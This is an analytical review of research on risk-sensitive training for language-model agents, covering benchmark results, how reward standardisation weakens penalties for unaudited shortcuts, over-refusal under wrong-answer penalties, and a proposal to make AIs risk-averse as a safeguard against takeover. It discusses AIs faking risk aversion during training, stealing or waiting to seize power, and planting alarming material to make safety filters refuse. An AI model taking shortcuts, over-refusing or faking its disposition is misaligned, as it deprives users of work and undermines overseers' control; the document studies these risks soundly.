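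The main test is SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 tasks from 64 business domains, with 918 for training and 377 for testing. The median probability of a hazard is 8%. In some tasks this probability applies to each of several items, and on average 12.4% of episodes contain a hazard. One task asks the agent to delete three old tables of price reductions. There is a 10% chance that the tables hold 1,126 approved prices that exist nowhere else. For two of the three models tested, every request ended with an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible. Dong and colleagues kept a task only if acting directly beat the best safe strategy by 0.03 to 0.30 on average. An algorithm that perfectly maximised the average would therefore act directly in every task.

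They also adapted CAPE-Bench, in which a hidden fact, such as who owns a file, decides whether an action breaks the rules. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One baseline, Lagrangian GRPO, comes from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the average reward but adds a penalty for harm, which grows while the harm rate is above a chosen limit.

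In the next table, harm is the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent did damage, and completion is the percentage of safe episodes in which it finished the job.

| Model and training | SafeTask harm | SafeTask completion | CAPE-Bench harm | CAPE-Bench completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 91.6 | 96.7 | 31.2 | 64.8 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Lagrangian GRPO | 99.1 | 99.4 | 91.4 | 95.3 |
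| TAP | 66.5 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, before training | 84.8 | 88.2 | 34.4 | 66.3 |
| GRPO | 99.3 | 98.9 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Lagrangian GRPO | 97.2 | 97.8 | 71.5 | 83.4 |
| TAP | 81.6 | 94.1 | 27.9 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, before training | 78.9 | 95.9 | 50.6 | 85.0 |
| GRPO | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Lagrangian GRPO | 96.8 | 95.8 | 67.6 | 98.6 |
| TAP | 56.9 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 96.1 |

Every model became more dangerous after training with GRPO and safer after training with TAP. TAP's improvement on SafeTask was modest, since 57% to 82% of hazardous episodes still ended in harm. For OLMo, asking the untrained model to be careful led to slightly less harm than TAP did (80.0% compared with 81.6%). Most results come from a single training run, and only TAP for Qwen on SafeTask had three.

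Training mostly preserved the models' general abilities. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen scored 83.0% before training, 82.8% after GRPO and 82.4% after TAP. In the same order, the scores were 82.3%, 83.0% and 82.8% for OLMo and 72.8%, 71.9% and 74.1% for Gemma. On a simple function-calling test, Qwen scored 95.5% both before training and after TAP, but 92.7% after GRPO. After TAP, however, Gemma was worse at recognising when none of the available tools applied. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 37.5% on one test of this ability and from 57.0% to 42.4% on another, while GRPO raised both scores. Dong and colleagues report no capability scores for Lagrangian GRPO.

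### Would a larger penalty have worked?

Dong and colleagues also tried GRPO with every negative reward multiplied by 4 or 8. These are the percentages of hazardous SafeTask episodes that ended in harm:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |
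| TAP without standardisation | 71.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 |

They conclude that changing the size of the penalty isn't enough, and that the designer has to change how the objective compares policies. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because GRPO standardises the rewards, including the penalty, before the update. No run used the average objective with a larger penalty and without standardisation.

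The table-deletion task shows why that run matters. Finishing the job earns 1, each tool call subtracts 0.05, a check subtracts a further 0.20, and the total reward after a catastrophe is −0.70. Acting directly takes two calls, so it earns 0.90 without a hazard and 0.74 on average. Checking first earns 0.65, or 0.55 if the agent must deal with a hazard, and 0.64 on average. Multiplying the catastrophe's reward by 4 lowers the average for acting directly to 0.53, so a learner that maximised the plain average would check. At the benchmark's median hazard rate and penalty, multiplying the catastrophe's reward by 8 lowers the shortcut's average by 0.39, which is more than the largest lead that Dong and colleagues allowed it.

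This example uses groups of 32 episodes of this task, in which four check first and 28 act directly. For simplicity, every check earns 0.65. About 5% of such groups contain no harmful episode. In those groups, rewards differ by only 0.25, so the standard deviation is small and each check gets an advantage of −2.65. That is nearly as low as the −3.06 that GRPO gives each harmful episode in a group with three of them. Averaged over all possible groups, weighted by their probability, the combined advantage of the four checks is −1.3 with the original penalty, −0.2 with four times the penalty and +0.1 with eight times. These figures fit the small improvement that Dong and colleagues found at a factor of 8. GRPO favours checking only when the penalty is much larger than checking needs to have the higher average reward, and even then only weakly.

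Direct evidence for this explanation comes from another task, where Li and colleagues found that the same enlarged penalty nearly eliminated shortcuts in all three runs without standardisation but in none of the runs with it.

Lagrangian GRPO keeps raising its penalty while the agent causes too much harm, but whether this fills the gap depends on how the algorithm combines the penalty with the reward. Girgis and colleagues show that if it adds the two and then standardises the sum, increasing the penalty also changes the divisor, which alters the weight on everything else. They recommend standardising the reward and the harm separately and then combining the results. In their version the weights on the two parts sum to 1, so a strong enough penalty can shrink the push against checking even in a group without harm. Dong and colleagues don't say which form they used, so the failure of their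 baseline doesn't show whether Lagrangian GRPO can fill the gap.

Sampling is less likely to be the problem on SafeTask itself, because at a hazard rate of 8%, 93% of groups of 32 episodes contain at least one hazard. At an audit rate of 2%, however, most small groups contain no audit. Wang and colleagues found that frequent, mild audits beat rare, severe ones even without standardisation, so removing standardisation would probably not be enough when penalties are that rare.

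Dong and colleagues did change the sampling on CAPE-Bench and a third benchmark, τ-bench. They produced hazards in 40% of training episodes instead of 10%, then weighted each hazardous episode by 0.25 and each safe one by 1.5 to restore the true proportions. SafeTask kept its original hazard rates. TAP's best results came from the benchmarks with extra hazards. For Qwen, harm fell to 0% on CAPE-Bench and from 51.2% to 3.1% on τ-bench, compared with 66.5% on SafeTask.

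More frequent hazards alone can't account for these results, because models trained with GRPO on the same mixture still became more dangerous. But the GRPO runs used only the original penalty, which was designed to leave the shortcut better on average. The tasks also differed in other ways. For CAPE-Bench, Dong and colleagues kept only tasks on which the untrained model sometimes took the careful path, and they first trained OLMo and Gemma on examples from Qwen.

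### Standardisation distorts TAP as well

TAP standardises rewards before it applies the exponential weights, so the weight on the worst episode depends on how far it stands out from its group and very little on the size of the loss. Suppose 31 of 32 episodes earn the same reward and one earns less. That episode's standardised reward is −√31, or −5.57, and its advantage is about −31, whether a catastrophe lowered its reward by 1.6 or one unnecessary tool call lowered it by 0.05.

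The same thing happens to the checks in the table-deletion task. Again, four of the 32 episodes check first:

| Group | Episode | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Check first | 0.65 | −2.65 | −6.87 |
| No harm | Act directly | 0.90 | +0.38 | +0.98 |
| Three harmful episodes | Check first | 0.65 | −0.15 | +0.97 |
| Three harmful episodes | Act directly, no harm | 0.90 | +0.39 | +0.99 |
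| Three harmful episodes | Act directly, harm | −0.70 | −3.06 | −9.54 |

In a group where nothing goes wrong, TAP discourages a prudent check more than two-thirds as strongly as it discourages a catastrophe in the group with three harmful episodes. Standardising amounts to setting k to 2 divided by the group's standard deviation. Here k is about 24 in the group without harm and 4.3 in the other, so the learner is more risk-averse in the group without harm. No fixed utility function changes with the group in this way, although Dong and colleagues present TAP as maximising the satisfaction of a user who has one.

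TAP still works in this example because nearly every group contains some harm. If the hazard rate were below about 7%, TAP's average update would discourage checking. If only one episode in 32 checked first, that threshold would be about 11%, close to the average rate on SafeTask. Real episodes differ in more ways than these, which should weaken the effect, but the effect may be one reason so much harm remained.

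In the audit example, TAP hardly helps. In a group of four honest rollouts and four shortcuts, the shortcuts' combined advantage is +3.9 without an audit and −3.9 when one shortcut is fined. At p = 0.02, the average over all groups is about +3.3, almost the same as under GRPO. Audits would have to catch about 16% of shortcuts before TAP discouraged them on average, however large the fine.

Dong and colleagues standardise rewards because, they argue, rewards within a group become more alike as training proceeds, so with a fixed k the exponential weights become nearly equal and the method turns back into GRPO. This is correct for small differences between ordinary episodes, but not for the catastrophe. With k = 2 and raw rewards, an episode that earns −0.70 has e^3.2, or about 25, times the weight of one that earns 0.90, however similar the other episodes are. An episode with a check has only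 1.6 times the weight of a direct success. Raw rewards thus preserve the difference between a catastrophe and a small loss of reward, which is the purpose of exponential utility.

Yet the version with raw rewards did worse on all three models, and it left OLMo and Gemma more harmful than they were before training. Dong and colleagues did not test their explanation separately. Whatever the reason, the method that follows exponential utility most closely did not work best, so TAP's success is not clear evidence for the objective they derived it from.

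### An experiment to separate the explanations

On SafeTask, the original penalty is too small to make checking worthwhile on average, and standardisation cancels much of any increase. When penalties are rarer, the lack of observations probably matters more. These causes interact because standardisation is most harmful in groups without a hazard, which are common only when hazards are rare. Changing one factor at a time could therefore miss a remedy that requires changing several together.

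A better experiment would vary four things independently: the objective, standardisation, the size of the penalty and the frequency of hazards or audits in training. Two settings of each would give 16 combinations, or 48 training runs if each combination is run three times. The objectives could be the plain average and exponential utility. The larger penalty should be large enough that checking has the higher average reward, and the two hazard rates could be 2% and 10%. If the experimenters add hazards, they should weight the episodes so that the objective doesn't change. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from training on more hazards or from giving hazards more weight in the objective.

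The most informative comparison is between exponential utility with the original penalty and the plain average with a matching larger one, both without standardisation. If both reduce harm equally, the new objective is only another way to set the penalty. If only exponential utility reduces it, the objective helps training in some way that the equivalence doesn't capture. If both work at 10% but fail at 2%, the designer needs to audit more often or make better use of the few audits that find something. If the plain average with a larger penalty works only without standardisation, the update is at fault.

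The experimenters would also have to control the size of the updates, because a large penalty can make them much larger if it isn't standardised. The runs should be long enough to show whether a success is only temporary, as it was when Li and colleagues used a heavier penalty. Some tasks should include harmless extra steps, to test whether standardised methods eliminate these as readily as they eliminate real damage.

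An informative run on CAPE-Bench would multiply the violation penalty by 4, which would need almost no new work. Dong and colleagues set the reward deducted for checking so that the shortcut leads by 0.10 on average. Violations carry a penalty of at least 1 and hazards have a true rate of 10%, so the larger penalty would lower the shortcut's average by at least 0.30 and make checking the better choice. With hazards in 40% of training episodes, practically every group of 32 would contain some, so standardisation should do much less damage. If GRPO learned to check under these conditions, averaging the reward would not have been the obstacle.

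## Does the caution help, and can others exploit it?

Once a designer has corrected the objective, the fine or the update, the policy is cautious about rare losses. Researchers also disagree about how that caution will affect its behaviour. Supporters of risk-sensitive objectives expect the policy to check before it acts. Sceptics expect it to refuse, hedge and give way to anyone who can make a disaster seem possible. The outcome depends largely on whether the agent can check easily, how the designer scores abstaining, and how often audits lead to fines for correct work.

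### Checking or refusing

With F = 30 and audits that wrongly fine 0.5% of honest work, a CVaR learner with α = 0.1 abstains. Suppose the agent has a fourth option, which is to check its work first. This lowers its return by 0.2 but rules out a wrongful fine. Checked work then returns 0.8 with certainty, which beats abstaining at every α and beats the shortcut at any α below 0.5, so α no longer has to stay above 0.15 to keep the agent from abstaining. If the check prevented only half of the wrongful fines, the agent would still abstain at an α below about 0.09.

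SafeTask offered such a check, which may be why models trained with TAP still finished at least 94% of its hazard-free tasks. In Greenberg and colleagues' driving test, the agent could drive more safely only by keeping more distance, and the plain CVaR driver kept too much.

For a language model, the cautious option is often to say "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and abstaining earns 0, answering pays on average when the chance of being right exceeds

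λ / (1 + λ).

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and abstaining 0, a model maximizing its expected score should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10. If abstaining scores −1 instead, the threshold for λ = 10 falls to 82%, and if abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, the model should always guess. If the grader marks a share e of right answers as wrong, the original threshold rises to λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − e)). At λ = 10, the model needs to be 96% sure when e is 5%, and it should abstain on every question, even those it is certain to get right, once e exceeds about 9%.

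These scores keep the plain average but raise the penalty. CVaR has the same effect for a single answer that is wrong with probability at most α, so experiments with heavier penalties are evidence about CVaR too.

### Heavier penalties for wrong answers

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. They used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation that could have cancelled the heavier penalties.

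| Penalty λ | Wrong answers | Abstained, easy puzzles | Abstained, hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 15% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 to 5 | under 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | under 1% | about 10% | over 95% |
| 20 | – | always | always |

Up to λ = 10, the model abstained mostly on puzzles it would have got wrong. But at λ = 10, it first abstained on nearly every puzzle, including 97% of the easy ones around step 80, and recovered only by about step 300.

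The model trained at λ = 20 never recovered. This was a failure of training rather than a sensible response to the penalty, because when Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 per puzzle, while a model that refuses everything gets 0. A likely reason the λ = 20 model didn't recover is an extreme form of the hot stove effect, in which a policy that always abstains gets the same reward every time, so every advantage is zero and training can't push it back towards answering.

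The trade-off was less favourable on harder material. On competition mathematics, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, raising λ from 0 to 1 removed about 5 wrong answers and one right answer per 100 questions. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers, but also about 25 right ones. The second step is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about seven times the benefit of a right one.

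Abstaining is less of a drawback if something else can answer the question. Mohamadi and colleagues tried giving each mathematics problem to the λ = 10 model first, then to models with λ of 5, 2 and 1 until one answered. This chain answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, with an average of 1.5 queries per problem. The λ = 1 model alone answered 87.6% correctly and 6.3% incorrectly, so the chain added little here. It might add more if the last step were a human expert.

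Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one model and stating the penalty in the prompt, which would be more convenient than training a separate model for each penalty. The abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. Liu and colleagues had more success with their adjustable-α model, perhaps because it has an additional network for the threshold.

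Without special training, 2025-generation models hardly reacted to a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Later models may behave differently.

A good test should also catch overcaution. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with four scoring rules, from +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to +8 and −1. If refusing scores 0, a model should answer under the first rule only when it is at least 89% sure. Under the last, even a random guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average, so any refusal is overcautious.

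### When the caution falls short

Training can also leave a model less cautious than it should be to maximize its score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a scoring rule that makes answering worthwhile only above a stated confidence level. They then tested it at levels of 65% and 85%, which were not used in training, and where always abstaining would score 0.

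| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Of those, wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the level | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, best recipe | 28% | 22% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Separate judge of the original model's answers | 31% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

Both kinds of training made the system far more careful, but on NQ-Open, a question set used in neither, it would have done better by not answering any of the questions. The comparisons between reinforcement-learning recipes were inconclusive because the differences changed sign between runs.

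Terven and colleagues point to a gap in the training signal. Their score gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the required confidence level from every answer, right or wrong. If every response in a group is an answer, this deduction is the same for all of them, so subtracting the group's average cancels it. The model can learn from the group which answers are right, but not that it should have abstained. The same problem arises in a batch of shortcuts with no audit.

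The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong, because it accepted only answers that matched a reference list. An annotator, working from labels that ChatGPT had proposed, reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of the 62 the grader had marked wrong were correct. The sample was not random, so the overall error rate is unknown. But at a required confidence of 85%, abstaining would be the best policy on every question if the grader failed more than 15% of right answers. Correcting only the reviewed labels raised the judge's score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004.

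### Caution as a side effect

Penalties for wrong answers make a model careful about what the designer penalised, but caution can also spread to unrelated choices. To look for this, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five tasks, 100 times each. The models described their attitude to risk, rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, chose among six coin-flip gambles, and divided money between a share index and government bonds. In the fifth task, they decided how much of $10 to stake on an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Staking the full $10 gains about $1.55 on average, which a model gives up if it stakes nothing.

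The models differed widely in their willingness to take risks, but each was fairly consistent across tasks and amounts, and models with higher safety ratings tended to take fewer risks. To find out whether safety training was the cause, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, from GPT-4o to the small Mistral-7B, on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. For every 10% rise in a model's ethics score, its willingness to take risks fell by 2% to 8%. The models remained cautious even when prompted to be more willing to take risks.

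The models forecast companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors. Light or moderate safety training sometimes made these forecasts more accurate, but heavier training made them too low.

The models were fine-tuned to imitate good answers, with no reward or penalty, so the study can't show what CVaR or exponential utility would do. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Still, the study suggests that a designer should test a cautious model on ordinary decisions, because the training examples weren't about investment but changed how the models invested.

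### Risk aversion as a safeguard

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes making AI systems risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources, as a safeguard in case their goals conflict with ours. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of seizing everything would refuse to cooperate for less than half of everything. Under exponential utility, a very large prize is worth hardly more than a moderate one. At k = 0.01 per dollar, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth, so developers could afford to pay it to cooperate.

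Too much risk aversion would defeat the purpose. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At k = 0.01 it cooperates, but if k is above about 0.07 it steals, because it cares so much about getting something that the amount hardly matters.

Repetition doesn't weaken this caution, though it can weaken caution based on CVaR. Forethought notes that if an agent with exponential utility turns down each of several independent gambles, it also turns down the whole set.

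The proposal concerns resources that the AI owns, not penalties in training. An AI that is averse to losing money may still take an audited shortcut, because the penalty reduces its reward, not its money. Forethought uses this separation. Hedge-fund traders are cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that lead them to take more risk with the fund's. Developers could similarly pay a risk-averse AI to take sensible risks on a user's behalf.

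### Does it carry over?

Developers can train an AI on small gambles but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. The proposal therefore works only if caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices between small gambles, then asked it to choose between a safe "Cooperate" option and riskier ones at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

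| Training | Chose "Cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |

The effect also appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. It is surprisingly strong given that the models were trained on such small amounts, but it is too weak to serve as a safeguard. If choices were independent, a model that cooperates 70% of the time would cooperate ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. The gambles were also hypothetical, and Zhang and colleagues call consistent caution an open problem.

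In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained a general disposition instead. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with k = 0.01 per dollar as the target, and put each one in the prompt of a copy of the model. They then trained the model to respond as the prompted copy would, but without the description. The training situations were open-ended, such as planning personal finances or allocating computing time, and none was a two-option menu with stated probabilities.

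The experiments used four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma. One set of tests changed the format of the decision, for example by placing it within a longer task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On the Qwen models, the best character-trained versions averaged 90% and 95% on the tests of risk aversion, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples from the benchmark. On the Gemma models, training on examples worked as well as character training or better. Caution about money also carried over strongly to computing time in the Gemma models, but less to lives saved or to another person's money. The weak transfer to other people's money would suit Forethought, which wants the AI to be cautious only with its own money.

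Some of the caution was excessive. At k = 0.01, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38, so the model should prefer the gamble to a certain $37 but not to a certain $39. Dhoot and colleagues tested several gambles close to the point of indifference, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every one. One of the character descriptions includes the phrase "I am risk-averse, not timid", so stating the distinction evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will observe it. All four models also favored immediate rewards more than before, though general knowledge scores barely changed.

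Critics of the proposal also worry that an AI that hides its goals might fake risk aversion during training. A cautious AI might also wait until a takeover was almost certain to succeed, and Forethought accepts that small payments would not restrain an AI that powerful. It hopes to buy useful safety work from weaker systems first. Some critics would rather have AIs that try early and fail, because they think a failed takeover would persuade more people of the danger than a confession a developer had paid for.

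### What a small threat is worth

Others can exploit an agent's caution. Suppose an agent is about to do honest work for a guaranteed reward of 1, and an opponent makes it believe that the work carries a 0.1% chance of a loss of 30. The table shows how much this belief lowers the value of the work to the agent. This reduction is also the most reward the agent would give up to remove the threat. The last two columns show the effect of exaggerating the loss.

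| Objective | Loss of 30 | Loss of 60 | Loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Entropic, k = 0.1 | 0.19 | 3.4 | 31 |
| Entropic, k = 0.2 | 1.7 | 25 | 65 |

CVaR multiplies the opponent's influence by 1/α, as long as the threat's probability is below α. At α = 0.1 the agent still values the work at 0.7 and continues, but at an α below 0.03 it would abstain. Exponential utility is especially sensitive to exaggerated threats. At k = 0.1, doubling the threatened loss from 30 to 60 multiplies the opponent's influence by 18.

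An opponent can also collect payments without stopping the work. Over 1,000 such threats, each of a loss of 30, an agent with α = 0.1 would pay up to 300. This would avoid a total of 30 in losses on average if the threats were real, and nothing if they were bluffs. A risk-neutral agent would pay at most 30. An opponent who can invent a large enough loss can manipulate that agent too, but its objective doesn't magnify the threat.

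The calculation assumes that the agent estimates probabilities and weighs them when it acts, as an agent with a distributional critic does. A policy without such a critic relies only on habits learned in training. The opponent would have to recreate the signs that preceded losses in training to exploit those habits.

CVaR protects an agent against an opponent who is willing and able to do harm. But an opponent who wants a concession only has to make harm look more likely, and the objective gives the agent no way to tell the two opponents apart. The agent can do so if it can verify threats at a small loss. If verification takes 0.05, the agent loses 0.05 to a bluff instead of 0.3.

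Training against opponents who adapt might also help. If the threats keep coming whatever the agent does, giving up 0.3 to avoid one is reasonable at α = 0.1. If opponents leave agents alone once they learn that those agents never give in, refusing lets the agent keep the full value of its work and should score higher even under a very cautious objective. But the tests of CVaR and exponential utility by Greenberg, Dong, Granados and their colleagues used hazards that struck at random, and Zhang's and Dhoot's teams tested choices between gambles. None of these experiments tested a policy trained with either objective against an opponent trying to exploit its caution, so the figures in the table are predictions from a model.

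### Bribes, false alarms and cautious cars

Forethought proposes that developers steer a risk-averse AI with small payments, and considers whether criminals or other AIs could do the same. It argues that such an AI cares more about whether it will be paid than about how much. Developers can build a record of keeping their promises, while an outsider's offer might be a test or a lie. If the AI sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer and at most a 50% chance of payment from an outsider, it will choose the developer's offer even if the outsider promises the whole universe. Critics reply that an AI so easily satisfied is also easy for an adversary to manipulate. Both sides rely on assumptions about trust, and the answer could change if the outsider were more credible than the developer.

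The reply also deals with offers, but threats work differently because exponential utility levels off for gains and not for losses. At k = 0.01 per dollar, the AI would pay about $314 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000. Keeping the AI poor limits this problem by limiting how much anyone can threaten to take. If everything it has, including future pay, is worth $394, it would pay only about $5 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing it all.

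This limit doesn't apply to threats to other things the AI values. Forethought acknowledges that a risk-averse AI that cares about human welfare might refuse an instruction because it slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Paying the AI helps if it could use the money to soften the catastrophe. If it is 90% sure it could, it will accept instructions that raise the risk about tenfold, but it would need to be 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase. When the original risk is tiny, a false report could plausibly make it seem to have risen that much. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare, and prefers an AI that follows instructions within fixed rules.

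Safety filters are open to a simpler kind of abuse. Suppose allowing a request is worth 1 to the user but risks a harm of 30. A filter that uses the average outcome blocks the request when the apparent risk exceeds 3.3%, while one that uses CVaR at α = 0.1 blocks it above 0.33%. Someone who wants to disrupt the service can add harmless but alarming-looking material to a document the system will read, and much less of it is enough to make the CVaR filter refuse. This argument rests on the thresholds. How easily the attack works in practice depends on the filter, and a second, more careful check of blocked requests would make it less effective.

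Other road users can exploit a cautious automated car without deception. A pedestrian who knows that the car will always stop can step out in front of it instead of waiting, and a driver can cut into the large gap it leaves ahead. In a simple model, a pedestrian steps out when the value of the time saved is greater than the chance that the car fails to stop multiplied by the harm of being hit. A more reliable car lowers that chance, so more people step out, and the car makes slower progress.

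Risk-sensitive objectives only partly explain this. A car that maximised its average return under a sensible reward function would also brake for a person in the road, because the person is in real danger. The choice of objective matters more for the gap to the car in front, where extra caution adds a little safety but encourages others to cut in. If other road users in a simulator don't react to the car's behaviour, this effect will be missing, and training there would make large gaps look better than they are.
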